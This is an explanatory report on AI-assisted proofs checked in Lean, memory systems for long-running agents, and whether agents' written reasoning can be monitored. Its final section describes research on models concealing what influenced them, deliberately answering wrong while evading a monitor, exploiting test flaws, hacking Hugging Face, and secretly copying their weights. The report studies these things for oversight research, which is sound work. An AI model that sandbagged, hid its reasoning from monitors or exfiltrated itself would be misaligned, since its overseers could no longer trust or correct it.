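Buckmaster and Alpöge relied on Lean earlier in the process. They spent about a year using language models to extend a method devised by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In August 2026 this gave them a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. According to Scientific American, they could verify the proof in Lean but had more trouble explaining it in English. Tao (2026) wrote that the pair had spent weeks reworking the models' arguments into an acceptable form. Because they had checked the proof in Lean, they knew they were not wasting this effort on a false proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that they held back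 a further result because its verification had not finished. It adds that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly.

In November the pair proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, a stronger kind of breakdown than the one OpenAI's agents had found. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations. Both proofs involved heavy use of AI and have Lean versions. Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the strategy for Navier–Stokes was to build an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The computational tool used in the discovery was therefore numerical calculation, not formal logic.

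On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could have refereed a proof that long by reading it, so other mathematicians needed Lean in order to accept the result, whatever part it played in the search.

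| Result | Did Lean guide the search? | Did Lean supply reward in training? | Who or what checked the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 Olympiad | Yes | Yes | Lean |
| OpenAI, 2025 Olympiad | No | Unknown | People |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 Olympiad | No | Unknown | People |
| Aristotle and Seed-Prover, 2025 Olympiad | Yes | Yes | Lean |
| dots-note-3.0, 2026 Olympiad | Unknown | Unknown | People |
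| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | Unknown | Unknown | Lean |
| OpenAI, ten problems, summer 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Lean |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, unforced Navier–Stokes | Unknown | Unknown | Lean |

### Does the result carry over to other fields?

The column on training has the most gaps, and it matters most to anyone hoping to apply these results elsewhere. A model that solves problems in prose may have learned to do so from millions of attempts that a program graded. The program needn't be Lean, since ordinary software can grade any problem whose answer is a number. So a model's success without a prover at exam time doesn't show that it could have become as capable without automatic checking.

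Some evidence suggests that such checking is only part of the explanation. The Olympiad marks the proof, and a correct final number can't show that a long proof is valid. When OpenAI announced its 2025 result, its researcher Alexander Wei said that the work had required going beyond rewards that are clear-cut and easy to verify, and that the model used general-purpose techniques and was not built for the Olympiad. If he is right, some of what a model learns from checkable problems, or from less exact kinds of marking, carries over to work that no program can mark. Outsiders can't easily tell how much carries over, but a developer could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one without any machine-checked rewards, and comparing them on proofs and on tasks outside mathematics.

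Programming is the field most like mathematics in this respect, because a developer can run a model's code against tests. The tests are less complete than a proof, but they provide millions of rewards that take little effort to produce. A shop's refund agent has much less to learn from. A program can check whether a purchase was within 30 days, but not whether a kettle is really defective or whether the shop meant its time limit to cover defects. Training the agent in Lean wouldn't answer those questions, because someone would still have to decide which formal statement was correct.

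A reliable checker also makes it practical to try many times and keep the attempt that works. Suppose 10,000 agents each write a proof and exactly one is right. If a human marker mistakenly passes 1% of the wrong proofs, about 100 will pass alongside the right one, and anyone choosing among them will almost certainly pick a wrong one. If a proof assistant checks the proofs against a correct formal statement of the problem, all the wrong ones should fail. OpenAI's agents worked together and didn't simply submit rival proofs, so this example doesn't describe their case. But it shows why using 130 billion tokens on a search makes more sense in mathematics than in, say, legal advice, where extra attempts add plausible answers but there is no dependable way to pick the right one.

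Failed attempts in mathematics also waste only computation, while an agent that tries thousands of bad ways to handle a customer's complaint or configure a hospital's computers may do damage each time. A mathematical problem contains all the information needed to solve it, but in most other jobs an agent has to look for information, which may be missing or false. The achievements of 2025 and 2026 are therefore strong evidence that a capable model can reason at length without a prover, but much weaker evidence of how well it will reason where neither its trainers nor its users can check the answer.

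## Do long-running agents need structured memory, or will plain notes do?

Agents sometimes have to look for information they have already seen. A coding agent may work out on Monday why a test keeps failing, then start a new session on Wednesday with an empty context window, so it needs somewhere to keep what it learned. Plain notes and a good search tool seem to be enough in most cases. Structured memory helps mainly when facts change or when a question needs a complete list.

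### Writing, finding and replacing memories

A larger context window only partly solves the problem, because rereading a long history for every request costs money and leads to context rot. Starting each session with no memory is also wasteful, because agents repeat earlier work. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured agents that searched folders of files and remembered nothing between sessions. On average, 42% of their directory listings repeated a listing from another session.

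Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. In formation, the agent saves what may be useful later, such as a customer's report that a kettle does not heat, rather than every word. In evolution, the system integrates the new item with the old ones, and may merge duplicates, settle conflicts or delete what no longer matters. In retrieval, it builds a query from the current task and puts the matching items in the prompt.

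An early and influential retrieval rule comes from Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which 25 characters, each run by a language model, lived in a small virtual town. Each character kept a list of observations in plain English, and the software gave every observation a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.5% for every hour since the character last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance when it stores the memory. Relevance measures how close the memory's embedding is to the query's. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the memories with the highest totals go into the prompt. (Park's team also rescaled each part across all the memories, a step left out below.)

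Suppose the shop from earlier has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, and its agent holds both rules:

```
question:  can this customer still return a kettle?

memory A:  "Refunds are given within 30 days."
           last retrieved 1 hour ago
           0.995 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.695

memory B:  "The refund period is now 14 days."
           last retrieved 100 hours ago
           0.606 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.306
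```

The old rule scores higher because the agent keeps using it, and each use makes it count as recent again. In practice the model would probably see both memories, since such systems retrieve several at once. It would then have to work out which rule is in force, because the formula doesn't represent that B replaced A.

### What the designs store

| Design | What it keeps | How the agent finds something |
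|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Every message, word for word | The model reads everything |
| Plain files | Notes in ordinary language | It opens files or searches for words |
| Vector search | Short passages or facts, each with an embedding | Software returns those closest in meaning to the query |
| Knowledge graph | Named things and the links between them | Software searches for a starting point and follows links |
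| Database with rules | Records with fixed fields | Software filters by field, and rules decide what to replace |
| Weights or activations | Changes to the model's own numbers | There is nothing to look up, because the memory alters the computation |

Many products combine several of these. Mem0, a commercial system that appears in most comparisons, uses a language model to extract short facts from conversations and vector search to retrieve them. It also has a graph version.

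Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) favour graphs in their survey *Graph-based Agent Memory*, partly because graphs are so general. A list is a graph in which each item links to the next, and a vector store is a graph in which everything links to everything else with varying strength. That is true, but it isn't a reason to build a graph, because an agent with a list or a vector store already has one by this definition. A better reason is that explicit links let an agent go from a customer to an order, and from there to a product recall, even if the recall notice is worded nothing like the customer's question.

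*NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) relies on rules more heavily than most. A language model turns each message into triples such as "user, works at, Meta", each with a confidence score. CLIPS, an expert-system tool, then applies fixed rules to them. For example, a new employer replaces the old one, but a new language is added to those the user already speaks. A short-term fact becomes long-term after three uses, and the system deactivates any short-term fact that goes unused for 24 hours.

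One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. A user reports starting a new job at Google in Mountain View. The language model extracts the employer but also infers that the user lives in Mountain View. The rules therefore retract the stored fact that the user lives in Menlo Park, a few miles away, although the user never mentioned moving. As with the misplaced bracket in the refund rule, the error was in the translation rather than the logic. Sultan and colleagues have not yet published scores for the system.

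Memory can also go inside the model. Titans, which Google researchers published at the end of 2024, adds a small network whose weights keep changing as the model reads. Surprising text changes them more, and older contents gradually fade. The researchers reported that Titans could find facts in texts of more than two million tokens. Among its successors, Atlas learns from a stretch of recent text instead of only the latest token, and Hope has parts that update at different speeds. But a shop could not open such a memory to check its refund policy or correct one line of it.

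### Comparisons with the same model

Two benchmarks dominate this field. LoCoMo consists of questions about ten long conversations between pairs of fictional people. LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 50 chat sessions and 115,000 tokens, according to *MemFit* (2026). Some of the LongMemEval-S questions are about facts that change during the history.

In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, SoMem, against several others on these benchmarks and a newer one, BEAM-100K. In SoMem, the agent writes topic notes in Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links) and decides for itself how to group and revise them. Every system in the table used GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, both to build the memory and to answer.

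| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 84% | 66% | 51% |
| A-Mem (linked notes with labels) | 60% | 63% | 51% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 80% | 73% | 49% |
| LightMem (facts condensed in stages) | 78% | 75% | 44% |
| E-mem (returns to past episodes) | 86% | 65% | 43% |
| SoMem (the agent's own Markdown) | 89% | 77% | 54% |

This is a good result for notes, though SoMem's notes are not entirely plain. Each statement carries a date and a link to the original message, and the software rejects any edit that breaks a link. The original messages mattered most. When Fu and colleagues hid them from the agent, its LoCoMo score fell from 89% to 80%. Hiding the topic notes lowered the score by only three points, and hiding an index of the links between notes lowered it by about one, which could be chance.

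The notes also did badly on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts. SoMem got 78% of them right, compared with 91% for Mem0 and 92% using the whole history. With DeepSeek V4 Flash instead of GPT-6 Luna, SoMem rose to 91% on those questions and from 77% to 90% overall. Changing the model made a much bigger difference than the two-point gap between SoMem and its closest rival.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a better result for graphs in *Harness the Memory*. They kept the scaffold fixed and tried 11 kinds of memory with three open models. On LoCoMo, Qwen3-32B scored 68% with a graph combined with vector search, 58% with vector search alone, and 67% when given the whole history. But the graph method took 29 seconds per question, while vector search took under three. Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights on the conversations scored 40%, although this method is much simpler than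 Titans, which they did not test.

The graph no longer performed best when the agent had to act. Short strategies distilled from past attempts worked best for household tasks in a simulated home, and an ordinary keyword index worked best for hard programming problems. Retrieving more memories helped the models answer questions but made them worse at acting. Huang and colleagues saw one model's attention shift from the current situation to the retrieved text as the amount of text grew.

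In *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), the ranking of memory systems depended on which model used them. The benchmark tested agents on questions about digital models of buildings, where some of the necessary facts had come up only in earlier chats. With Grok-4.3, Mem0 got 32% right, Markdown notes that cited the original messages got 25%, a graph got 21%, and notes without citations got 18%. When Gemini 3.5 Flash used the same stored memories, the notes came out ahead. Gemini searched much more, querying Mem0 about eight times per task, while Grok averaged fewer than two.

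All of these memories lost a lot of information. An agent with all the user's earlier messages in its prompt got 83% right. The graph did poorly partly because it scattered a single specification across several points and links, so the agent retrieved fragments. The notes improved to roughly Mem0's level when Du and colleagues told the agent writing them to record each outside value separately in a fixed layout, so a little structure inside a plain file helped.

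Organising files into folders seems to save effort without improving answers. *Librarian Agents* (2026), which trains models to arrange files for later questions, tested putting all the files in a single folder. Accuracy hardly changed (58%, compared with 56% when the files were organised), but the answering agent used about 50% more tokens to navigate them. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that organising a large store roughly halved the work of searching it, but no agent gave better answers as a result.

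The format of information in the prompt also matters. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) had small open models play a three-disk Tower of Hanoi and a game about delivering a message, with the current position described either in sentences or in symbols. Sentences were the most reliable across models. When a code-like dictionary listed the disks on each peg, Llama 3.3 70B's score on the Tower of Hanoi fell from 0.67 to 0.27, while DeepSeek-R1-14B's rose from 0.33 to 0.45.

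Wong and colleagues conclude that structured formats help mainly models with a strong background in code. That is plausible, but the improvement for DeepSeek-R1-14B was not statistically significant. All of these models are also far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, which read and write structured text every time they call a tool. Replacing the full history with a short summary helped more clearly, raising DeepSeek-R1-14B's score on the Tower of Hanoi from 0.46 to 0.70.

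### Facts that change, and complete lists

The best evidence for structure comes from questions that a similarity search handles badly. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 234 scenarios in which facts change over many sessions. For example, the amount of outside help a project needs may depend on its workload. A later session changes the workload, and the agent has to say how much help the project needs now. Most of the conversations are only about 3,000 tokens long, so they easily fit in the context window.

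The models still did badly. With its reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15% of the questions correctly when it had the whole conversation in its prompt, 17% with a graph, and 21% with vector search. Fan and colleagues' own system, StateMem, got 36%. StateMem stores each fact as a record with a source and links to the facts it depends on. When a new fact replaces an old one, StateMem marks the old one as superseded and withholds it from the model.

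Marking superseded facts accounted for most of the improvement, raising the score from 17% to 30%. The links between facts helped less. Removing the step that flags every fact that depends on a changed one raised the score slightly, to 37%. Fan and colleagues treat their overall margin as an upper bound, because they designed the system around the kinds of mistake the test is meant to provoke. On a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem did no better than a graph.

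They also left the stored memory alone and changed only the final prompt, which gave the model the transcript and told it to list each relevant value's history in order and identify the current value before answering. This raised scores by 32 to 67 points across six memory and search systems. Judging by a comparison with a prompt of similar length, 15 to 32 of those points came from the structure itself. An agent with plain-text memory can therefore get much of the benefit by organising the facts when it needs them.

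Complete lists are harder to produce this way. If a shop asks which customers got refunds under the old policy, a vector search returns the closest few matches and cannot show that there are no others. Adam (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents*, tested this on the documentation of an open-source programming tool. One memory was a graph of 835 records that labelled each item by type, such as decision, constraint or lesson, and recorded which decisions had replaced others.

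| Kind of question (scores from 0 to 1) | Labelled graph | Mem0 | Plain files |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every matching record | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Establish that something is absent | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Trace which decision replaced another | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Adam works for the company that develops the graph, so these figures are a vendor's claim. He also took some of the expected answers from formal database queries, which suits a graph well. But the explanation makes sense and the gaps are very large. The graph and Mem0 also did equally well where one would expect them to, on ordinary lookups and on lists with only two items. Adam found that the graph lost its advantage if the agent didn't label the records properly. An ordinary table with columns for type and status might answer many of the same questions, so the results are stronger evidence for labelled records than for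 graphs.

### What the benchmarks miss

LoCoMo conversations are short by current standards. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives their length as 9,000 to 16,000 tokens, and another paper gives about 26,000. Claude Opus 5.5's context window could hold eight complete LongMemEval-S histories. These benchmarks can show whether a memory helps a model find things or saves money, but they rarely test a history too long for the model to read in full. Yet Huang and colleagues surveyed 52 memory systems and found that LoCoMo and LongMemEval made up 62% of the benchmark use they counted.

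Vendors' scores need particular care. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) claims 74.0% on LoCoMo for an agent that just searched files, compared with the 68.5% Mem0 had reported for its graph version. Letta sells a product that competes with Mem0's, and its files had embeddings, so the agent used vector search as well as word matching. *Memanto* (2026), a paper from the makers of another rival product, notes that Mem0's graph version barely improved on its vector version in Mem0's own tests.

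Borro, Macarini and colleagues (2026), in *Memori*, claim 82% on LoCoMo for their company's mixture of triples and summaries, and list 88% for a model that simply read the whole history. Their system came fairly close with a twentieth of the tokens, but the higher score for the full history counts against their conclusion that good memory depends on structure rather than larger context windows.

A memory system's score is of very little use to a buyer unless its rivals ran under the same conditions. Mem0's LoCoMo score is 62% in the comparison that Borro and colleagues reprint, 80% with GPT-6 Luna in Fu and colleagues' tests, and 46% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Fan and colleagues'. The model differs each time, and so do other details, such as which questions count and which model marks the answers.

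Most of these tests also ask questions about the past, whereas an agent mainly needs memory to act. *MemoryArena* (2026) links tasks across sessions, so an agent must use what it learned in earlier sessions to shop, search or plan a trip in later ones. Models with nearly perfect LoCoMo scores scored only 40% to 60% on MemoryArena, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes other recent tests. LongMemEval-V2 contains questions about what happened during an agent's earlier work on websites, including which failures kept recurring, and CL-bench requires a model to apply unfamiliar rules and procedures that it has just read. The paper's own exam grades agents on professional tasks and lets each scaffold use its own method for choosing what to remember. Its results are closer to what a company wants to know, though an agent may do poorly for reasons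 unrelated to memory.

### What working agents use

Developers have mostly chosen files. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* reports that deployed agents increasingly keep their long-term memory in folders of Markdown, which they read and reorganise with general file tools. Claude Code loads a Markdown file of project instructions when a session starts. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2025 that the lead agent in their research system saved its plan to memory at the start so that it would keep the plan if the context passed 200,000 tokens.

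One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on programming, which makes them good at using files. Files are also easy to set up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a design review where the plan included a vector database and a knowledge graph before anyone had asked the system a question. It recommends starting with text search over the agent's records and adding a graph only after text search has failed on questions about how things are connected.

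Even so, working agents use some structure. In a November 2025 report on long-running coding agents, Anthropic's engineers described having Claude build a web application over many sessions. Claude kept its progress notes in a text file but its list of more than 200 features in JSON, a format with named fields. Each feature counted as failing until Claude had tested it. The engineers chose JSON because Claude was less likely to overwrite a JSON file inappropriately than a Markdown one. Coding agents also rely on version control, which stores every change to the code with a date and a description, so much of their memory is already structured by tools that long predate language models.

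### Training models to manage their own memory

In all the systems above, people decided when the model should save something and what it should do with it. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning to train a model to make those decisions. *Mem-T* (2026) divides earlier attempts into MemAgent and Mem1, which manage working memory, and Memory-R1 and Mem-α, which mainly manage facts.

MemAgent, from 2025, reads a long document in pieces and rewrites a short plain-text memory after each one. It was trained on texts of 32,000 tokens, and its reported accuracy fell by less than 5% on texts of 3.5 million. Memory-R1 learns whether to add, update, delete or leave alone each entry in a store of facts. It was trained on only 152 questions, and its reported results beat those of hand-designed systems, including Mem0.

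These results suggest that training can beat hand-written rules for small models on this kind of test. They are much weaker evidence about the leading models, which may already manage notes well because of their general training. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* found that files became less organised as they accumulated under every model except the strongest. Changing the file tools altered the result as much as changing the model did, so hand-made design still matters even when the agent decides what to write.

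Memory that a model is trained to write can still be readable to humans, as MemAgent's notes are ordinary text. But MemAgent's training rewarded only correct final answers, so it didn't specifically encourage notes that a human reader would find clear or complete.

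## Can an agent's ordinary written reasoning be trusted as a record?

An agent that reasons in text produces a record without extra work. If that record were reliable, an inspector could read it to learn why the shop's agent paid for the kettle, and a solver's log would add little. The record is most reliable when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing. On easier tasks the text may still be accurate, but the model can do them without writing, and a growing number of tasks are easy in this sense.

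### Why hard tasks leave a trail

The best-known case for reading agents' reasoning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its argument resembles the Translucent Thoughts conjectures. It argues that the most worrying harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably require more planning than a transformer can do without using the text as working memory. Models also learn to write from human language, so people can understand their writing by default.

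Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to think out loud and its propensity to do so. Models often write down reasoning even when they don't need to, which helps overseers. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. However, further training can change this propensity.

Another reason to expect candour is that developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer rather than its chain of thought, so the chain can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. This advantage would disappear if developers started rewarding reasoning for looking good.

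The group acknowledges gaps in this argument. If a task is hard, some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but the incriminating part could still take place in the model's activations. Some dangerous actions, such as deleting a company's backups with a single command, may also need hardly any reasoning.

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish a chain of thought that rationalises a decision from one that computes it. An agent that refuses a loan because of the applicant's name could easily write a respectable reason afterwards. But if it needs written reasoning to work out a complicated fraud, it can't leave that reasoning out. They found that models could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with a lot of help.

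### Testing whether the text mattered

Nobody can tell whether a chain of thought is faithful just by reading it. Researchers therefore change something and see what happens to the answer. One common test plants a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to C. The hint probably caused the change, although testers have to allow for models that sometimes switch answers at random.
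4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Chen's team also trained a model in settings that rewarded the wrong answer a planted hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

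These results count against treating a model's written reasoning as a complete account of why it chose its answer. They are weaker evidence about hard tasks, because a model can copy a letter from a hint without working anything out. When Emmons's team repeated earlier experiments but made the misbehaviour too difficult for the models to do without writing, the misbehaviour showed in their written reasoning.

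Another test is to edit the reasoning. Suppose the shop's agent has written that the customer bought the kettle 12 days ago. A tester changes this to 42 days and has the model continue. If the agent now refuses the refund, the sentence affected its decision. If it still approves it, the sentence may have had no effect, or the agent may have reread the date in the customer's message and used that. Testers can also cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer immediately. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and very little for others. On most tasks, the larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

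In the paraphrase test, another model rewords the chain of thought without changing its meaning, and the original model answers from the new version. If accuracy falls, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss. Lanham's team saw almost no fall, so the benefit of the text didn't come from its exact wording, at least for the models of 2023.

No single test is enough. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) matches each test to a different failure. Hint tests detect reasons that a model made up after deciding. Edit tests detect text that gives the model room to compute without describing the computation, like the strings of numbers that improved Astra's maths scores. Paraphrase tests detect hidden meaning. A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the others, so a single faithfulness score leaves out a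 lot.

### Correct answers from invalid traces

It is often hard to tell whether a reasoning step written in ordinary prose is valid. Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* by using A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a maze. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and always picks the one with the lowest estimated total distance. Its log follows fixed rules, so a program can check every line.

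Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on mazes, each paired with the correct route and a log of the steps the A* search algorithm took to find it. Models trained on these logs wrote their own log before giving a route, and they performed much better than models trained on routes alone. But they sometimes gave a correct route after an invalid log, even though every log in their training data was correct.

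The researchers then shuffled the training data so that each maze came with the log of a different maze. Models trained on these irrelevant logs solved about as many mazes as before, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Any benefit the models got from writing a log therefore can't have depended on the log describing the search for that maze.

Because the checking is exact, this result is strong evidence of what can happen. It may not hold for Claude or GPT-6 Astra, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing before being trained to reason, while the maze models were never trained on language that conveys meaning. Still, an inspector shouldn't treat a correct answer as proof that the steps before it are valid, or assume that valid-looking steps produced the answer.

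### What developers reported in 2026

Davies and Bearman argue that overseers can rely on a chain of thought only if five conditions hold, and suggest what developers should disclose about each.

| Condition | What developers should disclose |
|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex work | Raw reasoning and details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
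| It reflects the model's actual computation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| A monitor reading it catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| It tells the monitor more than the actions alone | Detection rates with and without the reasoning |

The first condition weakened noticeably in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, and says that Astra can do a much larger set of tasks without any chain of thought.

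OpenAI measures monitorability by having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced it or whether its code cheats on a test. The score is the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor detects, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly rules out. A monitor that detects 90% and rules out 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it rules out none.

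When the monitor read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more but remained on two tests. In one of them, researchers added a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so on this test an inspector might have learned more from the answer than from the reasoning.

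The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also examined Astra, and its results appear below with OpenAI's. "Control" here means following an instruction about how to write the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. Control is undesirable because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to mislead.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
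|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on maths without written reasoning (Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Control of reasoning about 1,000 tokens long (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control of reasoning (Institute) | 48% | 93% |

The time horizon matters most for the argument from necessity. The Institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure of 30.9 minutes. But that figure falls within the 15 to 40 minutes that Think Fast's testers guessed, and even half of it would be a large increase.

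OpenAI also told both models to get questions wrong on purpose and conceal it. A monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors and fewer than 11% of Astra's. We would expect this if the written reasoning is dependable only when the model needs it, since giving a wrong answer takes little thought. Checking the models' actions doesn't help much either, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one.

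Monitoring worked much better when the hidden task was hard. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems that took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens while it did ordinary programming. A monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions detected the hidden work every time. So Korbak and colleagues' argument still seems to hold for Astra, but it covers fewer tasks than it did for earlier models.

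OpenAI released the model anyway. It points out that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told Astra to hide something, and that Astra respected security restrictions more often than Sol. It monitors actions as well as reasoning. That is a reasonable case for this release, but it relies on the model's good behaviour more than on anyone's ability to check it. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that models are aligned. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary on the card, is more pessimistic and gives very high odds that within a year monitoring written reasoning will no longer do what people now use it for.

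Control rose during reinforcement learning and was associated with the ability to work without writing, but the cause of the increase is unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and quite confident that changes in the model's design did not cause the increase. The company's statement about control would not settle whether looping explains how much Astra can do without writing, even if Astra is looped. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed that it is.

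Other developers have seen milder changes. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. With the prompt that worked best, Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but found its reasoning legible and informative. It saw no sign that Argon obscured its reasoning unprompted. After adjusting for length, Argon had no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

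So the decline isn't uniform, and Astra may be an outlier. But in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that it had invested heavily in monitorability but was preparing for its possible loss.

Reading an agent's reasoning is still useful. Davies and Bearman recount that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. Reasoning can also show when a test result deserves less weight. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote about the possibility of being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo therefore treated Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as weak evidence.

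For most outsiders, getting access to an agent's reasoning is a more basic problem than knowing whether it is faithful. The shop that runs a refund agent usually sees summaries instead of the raw text, and the Institute found that up to 80% of such summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. The raw text can also be hard to read. The Institute could generally follow Astra's compressed style but found more phrases with no clear meaning than before. When OpenAI published some agents' reasoning in an incident report, it added plain-language interpretations.

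Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each left out at least part of what the five conditions require, although every item had appeared in at least one developer's reports. The companies also use different tests and mostly run them privately, so it is hard to say whose models are easiest to monitor.

### Recovering reasoning that nobody wrote

If models do more of their reasoning in activations, translating it back into text would reduce what inspectors lose. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tried this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* with Coconut and a similar design called CODI, which both take a few hidden steps in place of written ones.

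The researchers first checked whether the hidden steps affected the models' answers. On two logic tests, the models almost always gave the same answer with every hidden step removed. Coconut's advantage over a model that answered immediately also disappeared once both had the same training. This supports the suspicion that Coconut's good logic scores came from its training rather than from richer thinking.

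For school maths, however, the models did need at least some of their hidden steps. One problem involved three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. For each hidden step, Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten tokens that the activations most resembled. The numbers 30 and 40 appeared at separate steps, before the total of 70. A search program then looked for complete solutions like this one, with every number in a workable order.

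On problems the models got right, the program found a complete correct solution 65% to 93% of the time, but it could also take numbers from the question itself. Without those numbers, the rate for Coconut built on GPT-2 fell from 93% to 65%, and the rates for the other three models fell from 65–71% to 8–17%. Those three mostly stored intermediate results and not the numbers used to compute them. Even when the program could use the question's numbers, it found solutions borrowed from unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so it wasn't just finding chance matches.

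Dilgren and Wiegreffe also looked for reasoning without knowing the solution beforehand. They guessed which sum a hidden step represented, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the step changed to match. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could verify a full chain in 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and in 67% if it had to pass all three.

That is encouraging, but the models had at most about a billion parameters and had learned their hidden steps from written solutions. A model that developed latent reasoning by itself might not store its steps as neatly. School arithmetic also suits the method because its intermediate results are single numbers.

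In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov directly compared versions of one small model trained to reason in writing, to reason in hidden steps, or to answer immediately. They then trained each version to rely on planted hints and tested whether a monitor could tell when a hint had changed the answer. The monitor saw only the response to the hinted question, so it couldn't compare answers with and without the hint. The scores below come from test sets that differed from the training data; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

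| How the model reasoned | Maths, reading text | Maths, reading activations | Everyday questions, reading text | Everyday questions, reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (answer only) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| In writing | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| In hidden steps (CODI, decoded into text) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

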